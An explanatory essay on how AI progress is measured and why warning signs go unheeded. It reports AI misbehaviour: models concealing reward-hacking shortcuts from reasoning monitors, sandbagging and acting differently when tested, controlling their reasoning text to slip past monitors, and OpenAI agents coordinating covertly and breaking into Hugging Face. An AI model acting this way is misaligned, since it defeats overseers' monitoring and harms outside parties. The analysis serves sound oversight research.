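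He found the first two the most plausible but ruled out none of them, and concluded that it was too early to tell.

Todd doubted the fourth because of arithmetic about research productivity. In an Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd thought this much too high, partly because an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimated the true figure at about 1.6. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain would help the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

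Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Anthropic estimated that even a true fourfold gain would less than double the pace of progress. Since researchers built Mythos with help from earlier, weaker models, AI assistance could hardly explain a threefold jump.

Revenue raised similar difficulties. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total's growth would speed up even if neither company's did. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, so an analyst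 who watches only the total would report a change point even though neither company's growth rate has changed.

The rise in the price of renting AI chips was harder to dismiss. The price had been falling by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote. Todd thought this might be an early sign that AI work was becoming more valuable, or a temporary rise caused by the popularity of coding agents.

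### Was Todd wrong?

Todd reasonably refused to declare an acceleration, because one model well above the trend is only one observation. In the CUSUM example, a single month of growth at three times the old rate would raise the total from zero to 1.5, about half the limit. The next few months could easily bring it back down.

Todd's two preferred explanations now look less likely. Later models stayed on the steeper trend, which makes a fluke unlikely, although Anthropic may partly have been catching up, given the figure of 1.4 for all developers. METR's confidence about training compute counts against the second explanation, but dprkay thinks METR may be ruling out only a lasting change in how fast compute was growing, which would still allow a single large increase with Mythos.

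Todd and METR may both be right about the role of AI, because they were describing different months. METR thought that other causes mattered a good deal in late 2025, and its 80% figure is for October 2026. It has published no estimate for the spring. AI may have become the main cause between Todd's article and METR's report, or shortly before Todd wrote.

Todd may have discounted the staff surveys by about the right amount and still underestimated what they meant for the following months. The typical answer was a twofold gain in February and about fourfold for Mythos. By October, staff were reporting gains of about twelvefold in informal emoji polls, which METR gave little weight. Greenblatt's figure of 1.6 was 40% of what staff had reported for Mythos, and applying the same discount to the October figure gives a gain of nearly fivefold. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of progress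 would initially have required making researchers four to nine times as fast, and would now require perhaps ten times, since the easier ideas run out sooner. A nearly fivefold gain is within the first range, so someone who distrusted the surveys throughout could still have seen a doubling coming by tracking how quickly the answers rose.

Another of Anthropic's indicators rose early. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day as they had a few years before, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If the overstatement stays fairly constant, growth in such figures is still informative, even though each figure is easy to dismiss on its own.

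Many others underestimated the speed-up too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected progress to accelerate substantially, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz says he was not surprised, and he criticises people who were surprised for ignoring what company insiders had been saying. Some of those insiders had said it loudly, but they had also made enthusiastic claims about earlier models, so it was hard to know how much to trust them this time.

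Better evidence could have existed in the spring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the staff survey behind it for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model posed very little risk of this kind, but found the published evidence inadequate to show it. It also said the report overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely, and asked for indicators that would change earlier. Anthropic could have run a larger and better survey at very little expense and without revealing any trade secrets.

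Todd ended with a list of things to watch over the next three months, including whether the next one or two major models would also be above the trend and whether anyone could better estimate how much AI was helping researchers. METR's November report addressed both questions about half a year later, using data that only Anthropic could supply. Two weeks after that report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

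## Measures that react late or stop working

Test scores can stay near zero while an ability develops, or stop rising once models can do nearly everything the test measures. Calculations of detection delay assume that scores rise as models improve. When they don't, analysts can apply CUSUM correctly and still report the change late or not at all.

### Tests that reward only complete success

Many tests of AI agents give credit only for a finished task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time.

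The table follows an imaginary series of models whose share of wrong steps halves every year.

| Year | Steps that go wrong | Tasks finished | Average steps before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.004% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2% | 4 |
| 3 | 10% | 12% | 8 |
| 4 | 5% | 36% | 12 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 60% | 15 |

Testers who make 50 attempts a year will probably see no successes in the first two years and about six in the third. The ability will seem to have appeared suddenly, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

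Researchers argued about such jumps for years. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply only at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

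Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), where they found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, appeared under just two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the answer exactly matches the right one, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they scored arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right string of digits, the improvement was gradual.

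Wei and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection but thought it could not explain everything, since jumps also appeared on some multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer's team seems to have been mostly right about the statistics, but its result is less reassuring than the word "mirage" suggests. A break-in that needs 20 correct steps does no damage until an agent can complete them all, so the harm to victims does jump, although someone who measured the individual steps might have predicted it.

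Later work suggests that such forecasts are possible but often unreliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) pooled existing data and found that the results of small models predicted those of larger ones on particular tasks in only 39% of cases. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that accuracy per step fell as tasks got longer, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Reasoning models largely avoided this problem, so an analyst who assumed their accuracy would decay as quickly as that of older models would have underestimated them.

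Even without all-or-nothing scoring, a measure can exaggerate or hide a jump if equal distances on its scale don't represent equal gains. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every available measure of AI has this flaw, so a tiny rise in a score may reflect a huge gain in ability. METR's time horizon is an example. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through most of the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so METR's graph probably exaggerated their progress in those years. This can't explain the growth since then,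 because horizons have been much longer than 30 minutes.

Testers could see the improvement in the table a year or more earlier by recording how far each failed attempt got. Between the first and second years, the average number of steps before a mistake rises from 1.5 to 4, while the share of tasks finished still rounds to zero. Recording partial progress takes more work than checking the final answer, because someone has to decide what counts as a step, and an agent may find a route the testers never thought of.

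### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is *saturated* when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose one model answers 97 of 100 questions correctly and its successor answers 99. The successor makes a third as many mistakes, which may be a large improvement, but a difference of two questions could easily be luck.

METR's time horizon shows how quickly a measure can stop working. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to how long a task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and METR can locate it only if the test set includes enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

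About three weeks later, METR published a time horizon estimate of roughly 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, that range spans about 16 months of progress. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, called the enlarged task set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

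The test was becoming less precise just as forecasters most needed it. In mid-January, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By early March this already seemed much too conservative. But Cotra did not take the figure of 12 hours literally, partly because METR had estimated rather than measured how long people need for many of the longest tasks.

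In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News story, Joel Becker of METR said its staff were "increasingly nervous" about the measurements they were publishing. The story goes too far in concluding that progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down", because a trend across many models can be clear even if the figure for each model is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling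 time.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, used a wider range of tasks to assess the abilities most relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, the update added tasks far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended ones. Abilities that a computer can check automatically were still improving exponentially. METR also tested judgement. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In another task, they designed new tests of AI, which METR's researchers graded.

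A yes-or-no verdict on usefulness hides most of the improvement in the design task, as all-or-nothing scoring does in the 20-step example. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But graded judgements take experts' time, and experts disagree. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to check.

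Harder tests may also be measuring the wrong thing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the work AI does inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam says the gap is growing.

This is a serious objection to forecasts that treat a time horizon as the length of job that AI can take over. It applies less to METR, which warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work and need less background knowledge. Naam's benchmark figures are also converted from another index, the ECI, so the conversion could account for part of the gap. Still, if the gap really is growing, adding longer tasks of the same clean kind would make the test more precise but wouldn't help much in predicting how soon AI could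 run a research project.

Saturation is easier to foresee than most failures of measurement, because testers know how hard their hardest tasks are. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a time horizon of about five hours. At one doubling every 131 days, models would have reached METR's 16-hour limit about seven months later, and METR posted its notice after less than six. If testers published estimates of when each test will saturate, funders would know when to pay for the next one. Testers could then run the old and new tests on the same models for a while, so that nobody mistakes a change of test for a change in AI.

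### Abilities that testers did not draw out

A model may be able to do something that testers never got it to do. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*, and small differences in method can greatly change the result. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues gave a set of arithmetic word problems to a model that OpenAI had already released. It solved 17.7% of them, and 78.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step". Anyone relying on the first figure would have badly underestimated what users could do with the same model.

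METR's testers therefore prepare each model before they measure it. METR says they try the model on a small practice set, choose the software that gives it tools, and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run it six times on each task in a larger set, and afterwards check whether it had a large enough text allowance to finish and whether it cheated. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks, which is a long time when companies release new models every few weeks.

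Good elicitation can't reveal an ability that no one has a test for. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, no benchmark existed for how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reports that a later benchmark, CoTControl, showed the model to be very good at this, and that in October 2026 it was still better than any current model. This matters for safety because monitors look for signs of misconduct in a model's written reasoning, and a model that can control its reasoning could leave those signs out. Cheng's finding doesn't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro has ever done so. A reader replied that the model was also an outlier on a different safety test, so it may not be typical.

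Models could also do badly on tests on purpose. METR says AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and behave better then, and that capable ones may also hold back on tests of ability. From a low score alone, testers can't tell whether the model held back or they failed to draw out its full ability.

Testers can give the model more time, more attempts or better tools and see whether its score still rises. If it does, they have found only a lower limit on the model's ability and should report it as one. They could also keep older models available and retest them whenever a new benchmark or prompting method appears. An unexpectedly high score would come too late to affect the old model's release, but it would show how much the original tests had missed, and so how much margin to allow for the next model.

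### Measures that lose their link to what they measure

METR had a good way to measure how much AI helps programmers, but it became less reliable as AI became more helpful. In a randomised trial, developers did some tasks with AI and others without it, and METR compared the times. AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced developers down. In the follow-up study, according to METR, some developers declined to take part or left out certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The follow-up therefore missed much of the work on which AI helped most, and probably underestimated the gain. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task was no longer a good measure of how much AI helped.

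A newer design avoids some of these problems. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody has to work without AI, so people have less reason to refuse to take part, and counting only active hours allows for agents that run in the background. But the study is a pilot on a single task, and because it compares two models, it can't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

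A measure can fail more dangerously when training rewards a model for looking good on it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng, describes a training run in which the model's written reasoning also affected its reward. The model sometimes took shortcuts that satisfied the automatic grader without properly doing the task. Over the course of training, it used words related to such cheating 61% less often, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

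Someone monitoring the run by counting those words would have reported that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen by a quarter. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their traces in the solutions did, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. A careful reader would still have caught most shortcuts, because the reasoning usually mentioned them. The trend is worrying because more training against the cheating, the usual remedy, would have improved the monitor's results while making it less reliable.

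The run was small, and Google did not release any model from it. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning from the grading process. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first one.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected.

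Google could recognise the problem because it could compare the reasoning with a second measure, the solutions themselves. A developer could do the same routinely by checking a random sample of solutions for shortcuts and recording how many of those shortcuts the reasoning mentions. If the share of unmentioned shortcuts rises, the monitor is failing, even if it raises fewer alerts. The check works only as long as nobody uses its results to train the model.

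### What outsiders see later than insiders

Outsiders usually measure released models, while company staff may have been using a better one for months. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and METR needs another month to publish a time horizon. If horizons double every 131 days, the company's best model would by then have nearly twice the horizon of the best one on the public graph. The delay can also be longer, because METR has limited staff and skips some models. It warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

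Outsiders could allow for the delay if it were always the same, but companies can lengthen it without telling anyone, for example by keeping a model that is good at hacking to themselves. The public graph would then flatten while progress inside the company continued or sped up. Internal use also carries risks, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test.

Public statistics are a poor substitute because they lag. In February 2026, when employment figures showed little sign of AI's effects, Becker told Sky News that economic statistics describe what happened some months ago, while much of the progress in software engineering was only a few months old. The figures were therefore weak evidence about the newest models and no evidence about models that companies had not yet released.

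Giving an outside group access shortens the delay, but readers still have to take much on trust, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it, so more openness would not have settled everything.

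Google reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in a safety report published the same month METR finished its work at Anthropic. Both findings may be correct, since the companies use different models and may have adopted them at different speeds. The findings may also rest on different definitions of acceleration, or Google may have set a higher bar for "significant". Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because no one has measured both companies in the same way.

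It would help a good deal if companies published, within a month, the date when staff began using each model and its score at that time on an index shared by all developers. They could do this without explaining how they built the model. Outsiders could then see the interval between internal use and release growing, and would know that the public trend was falling behind.

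## Why people who see a sign may not act on it

Even a prompt and accurate measurement is useless if the people who see it carry on as before. Staff at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board in late May 2026 and again on 27 June, and nobody stopped the agents either time. The staff may not have been unusually careless. Psychologists have found that sensible people will sit in a room filling with smoke and do nothing if the people around them do nothing.

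### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room, then let in white smoke through a vent after a few minutes. Some students were alone, some sat with two other students, and some sat with two actors told to ignore the smoke. Within four minutes, 75% of the students who were alone had reported the smoke, but only 10% of those sitting with the actors ever did. Somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups of three real students, although the smoke eventually filled the room. An open textbook from Lumen Learning gives most of these results.

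If three students each behaved as they would alone, at least one would report the smoke about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38%. Luck could hardly explain so large a gap, even in a sample of only eight groups.

Part of the problem was that groups were slower to notice the smoke. Students on their own noticed it after about five seconds, while the first person to notice it in a group took more than 20. People in the groups then glanced at the others, saw calm faces and took this as a sign that nothing was wrong, while the others were doing the same. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*.

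Embarrassment may also have kept students in their seats, since people don't want to be seen panicking over steam. Someone who has privately recognised a danger needs only an acceptable excuse to act, but someone reassured by the calm of others needs better evidence. Embarrassment and reassurance probably both play a role. *Booze, Bars, and Bystander Behavior* reports that people who had drunk alcohol helped faster when others were present, which suggests that inhibition is at least part of the problem.

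In another experiment from 1968, students talked over an intercom and heard one of the others apparently having a seizure. They could not see how anyone else was reacting. The last column of the table is calculated from the textbook's figures, assuming that bystanders decide independently.

| Bystanders who seemed to be listening | Participants who went for help | Chance that at least one would help |
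|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person became much less likely to help as the number of listeners grew, presumably because each thought that somebody else would. But the victim's chance of getting help hardly changed. In the smoke experiment, where people could watch each other, three students together were much less likely to report the smoke than one student alone. Comparing two experiments is risky, but it suggests that a group is in most danger when its members can see each other looking calm.

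Later research is more encouraging about obvious emergencies. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues pooled data from more than 7,500 people and found that the presence of others did less to discourage people from helping when the situation was clearly dangerous. In 2019 Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. *Bystander Effect* notes that, in this study, somebody was more likely to help when more bystanders were present.

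The notes that agents left for each other in May were ambiguous, more like the smoke than a street fight, and the people who saw them worked among specialists who might be expected to understand them better. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they thought someone more competent was present. An engineer who sees a strange log may similarly assume that the security team is dealing with it, and the security team may assume that the researchers running the experiment understand it.

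Seeing other people's reactions can also help, if those reactions are honest. In a 1973 experiment by Darley and colleagues, people seated face to face responded to a loud crash nearby far more often than those seated back to back, probably because they saw each other startle. Colleagues may get some of the same benefit if they write down how worried they are before sharing their answers.

### Would anything count as a fire alarm?

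In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the smoke experiment to argue that there is no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Some researchers thought AGI was so distant that work on its dangers could wait. Yudkowsky replied that they were implicitly waiting for an event that would make it clear to everyone that it was time to start, and that no such event would come. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2021) agreed with about half of his essay but thought he had misunderstood how people escape fires and other dangers.

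Yudkowsky points out that people leave a building for a fire alarm but hesitate over smoke coming from under a door, even though most alarms are false and the smoke is stronger evidence of fire. He argues that the alarm works by creating common knowledge: everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody will look foolish for walking out.

Grace doubts that alarms have this power. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but a participant surrounded by actors stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for instructions, then readily left when a person in a vest told them to. Grace suspects that alarms work partly because they wake people, partly because they are unbearably loud, and partly because schools and employers have rules that everyone must go outside. People write such rules long before any fire, when they don't risk embarrassment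 by being cautious.

Much of this evidence is videos, tweets and Grace's own experience, so it can't establish how alarms usually work, but it does show that an alarm is not always enough. Rules are also useful in practice. OpenAI has now made pausing the default after the most severe alerts, so a responder who pauses a run is following a procedure and doesn't have to defend a personal feeling that something is wrong.

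Yudkowsky argues that experts may not be able to give the signal for AGI, because they often can't see a breakthrough coming. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers flew, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Researchers outside the leading project know even less. They also can't judge how close AGI is by how difficult their work feels, because companies pay their best engineers to work on whatever is still difficult.

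Yudkowsky suspected that many confident forecasts were not based on any real model. At a conference where eminent researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best recent result was between 50 and 60%, and a few months later a new system reached about 70%.

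The flight and fission examples show that experts can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose them for that reason. The physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In 1939, the year of Fermi's doubts, he helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt, who set up a committee on uranium. When Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10%, his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Szilard and Rabi didn't need a better forecast than Fermi's to take the danger seriously, because they thought a lower probability was enough.

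Grace likewise doubts that people need an agreed signal. When people smell faint smoke, somebody usually asks whether the others have noticed it, somebody else goes to look, and concern rises or falls with what they find. A few people accept the embarrassment of speaking up early, which makes it easier for the rest. Impersonal evidence also helps, because worried people don't have to rely on their own judgement. By 2021 they could cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome about as bad as the destruction of the world.

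Yudkowsky expected some warning signs, but he thought people could explain away every one until very late. It seemed to him that leading researchers would believe AGI was close only when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling hard, or when a machine's conversation impressed them as truly intelligent. By then, he thought, AGI would have arrived or nearly arrived. Even if it became respectable to say that AGI was 10 or 15 years away, he expected others to keep objecting.

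Against this, Grace lists dangers that people took seriously without a single decisive event. In 1976 a report by the US National Academy of Sciences supported the theory that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and bans followed. Scientists did not announce the hole over Antarctica until 1985. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions for splicing genes, after a few of them raised concerns that others disputed to the end. Concern about climate change and Covid also rose without universal agreement. Even the bombing of Hiroshima did not produce an immediate, obvious response, as Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

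These cases are good evidence that people can act on a disputed sign, but much weaker evidence that they will act in time. Grace concedes that the usual process of argument doesn't obviously look adequate for AI. The main international treaty on the ozone layer came in 1987, 11 years after the academy's report. That delay was tolerable because the damage built up slowly, but it would be far too long for a technology whose abilities, on some measures, double in months.

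Public concern about AI has risen since 2017 without a fire alarm, as Grace's account would predict. In 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the signatories did not agree on what to do, and other prominent researchers rejected the statement, which is the kind of dispute Yudkowsky expected.

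### How anomalies become normal

People who repeatedly see an anomaly cause no harm can stop treating it as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in a 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing the seven people aboard.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to damage them, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eroded one. They investigated, estimated how much erosion a ring could survive, and concluded that there was a safe margin. When later flights came back with more damage, they repeated the analysis. Erosion had begun as a violation of the design, but the engineers gradually came to expect it and to accept it within limits, which they then widened to fit the damage they had seen.

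According to Vaughan, this happened without anyone breaking the rules. Engineers reported the damage, managers reviewed it, and each decision seemed reasonable compared with the previous one. Orange Pill Wiki's *Normalization of Deviance* summarises the sequence as observation, assessment, normalisation and a shift in the baseline. When gas had eroded one ring a third of the way to the point of failure, officials called this a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand what was happening.

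On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the rings. But they had seen damage after a warm launch too, and when they compared the damaged flights with each other, temperature didn't seem to make much difference. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches below 65°F (18°C) had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. Years of accepting damage had also reversed the burden of proof, so managers pressed the engineers to show that it was unsafe to fly.

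OpenAI's staff had similar reasons to get used to odd behaviour. OpenAI notes that AI systems have exploited flaws in their scoring for at least a decade. One early program, meant to win a boat race, learned to circle and collect the same targets instead of finishing. Most such tricks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. Someone who had seen hundreds of them might see an agent leaving notes in a software store as another familiar nuisance, and miss that it was also the start of cooperation between agents that were supposed to be separate.

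Mowshowitz goes further in *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, arguing that OpenAI expected its models to keep trying to get onto the internet, so nobody thought a blocked attempt, or even an occasional successful one, was worth noticing. That would be a clear case of normalised deviance, but Mowshowitz infers it mainly from the staff's inaction. To confirm it, an investigator would need to use records of earlier, milder incidents to show that staff tolerated in June what they would have stopped a year before.

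Relaxing a standard can be reasonable, because most anomalies are harmless and a company that never learned to ignore any of them would constantly stop work. It is reasonable when people have found the cause of an anomaly and shown that it can do no damage. If they have only observed that nothing bad has happened yet, they may have been lucky, and each further lucky run will make them more confident. A team can guard against this by comparing each anomaly with the original standard, instead of with the last exception, and by counting the exceptions.

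### Milestones that lose their meaning

Something similar happens to signs of progress. People name an achievement that would show AI to be truly intelligent, a machine achieves it, and they conclude that it didn't require much intelligence after all. Yudkowsky thinks such sceptics have a point, although enthusiasts often accuse them of moving the goalposts. He argues that the first impressive tasks machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned a little about progress in AI, but more about how far they had overestimated the difficulty of chess.

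Bayes' rule shows how it can be reasonable to think less of a test once AI passes it. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a test requires general intelligence. The forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of passing by a certain date if the test does require it, and a 30% chance if some narrower trick is enough. If AI passes, the probability that the test requires general intelligence falls from 80% to 40% (0.04 out of 0.10). But the forecaster should also think AI more likely to have general intelligence than before, since there is still a 40% chance that passing required it. People who dismiss a milestone tend to make only the first adjustment. If they do so for every test, they can watch AI pass all of them without becoming more concerned.

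Alan Turing proposed the best-known milestone, the Turing test, in 1950. A judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73% of the time. The result got some press attention but changed little. By then hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots, and many had concluded from experience that a machine could converse fluently and still make silly mistakes.

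The same thing happened with Olympiad mathematics, although some people had said beforehand that it would be significant. By early 2022 Yudkowsky had put the probability that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, by 2025 at 16% or more. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected smoother progress, put it at about 8%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores of 35 out of 42. The mathematician Terence Tao cautioned that such results depend heavily on the conditions, since students would also do better if they had more time or could submit only the best of many attempts.

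Yudkowsky had given the milestone at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so reaching it was evidence for his view over Christiano's by a factor of about two, which is useful but far from decisive. Someone who had only said in 2022 that olympiad gold would be "a big deal" could later have claimed either that the result meant nothing or that it settled the argument. Yudkowsky and Christiano could claim neither, because they had stated their probabilities in advance.

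### What followed the Hugging Face intrusion

The intrusion of July 2026 is a better test of Yudkowsky's argument than any exam result, because it did real damage and the company responsible, OpenAI, called it a warning. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted version fairly quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, reports that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company estimated that monitoring now used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

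These measures were expensive, so OpenAI evidently took the danger seriously, but they were also limited. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls the pause narrower than the word implies, although it also reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that safety matters more than any company's momentum.

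OpenAI attributes the slowdown both to the intrusion and to early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company had first said earlier in August that it was pausing some work because of what it had determined about Astra. A test result may therefore have contributed as much to the pause as the intrusion did, and outsiders can't tell how much each mattered.

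According to Axios, Anthropic reported the breaches by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure. If Anthropic found them by going back and searching, then OpenAI's disclosure led it to signs it had missed.

People had known since July that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, but the argument about slowing down AI development revived only at the end of August, more than a month after OpenAI admitted its agents' role. Platformer connects the revival to METR's report on the agents' behaviour and to two accounts of the attack published after the report, one of them by Ajeya Cotra, who had worked on the investigation. People seem to have reacted more strongly once they could read what the agents had written to each other.

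In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. At the end of that month the White House obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies. The order of events is weak evidence that the intrusion led to either. The same months brought the findings about Astra, Anthropic's disclosure and growing concern about AI speeding up its own development, any of which could have prompted company leaders or officials to act.

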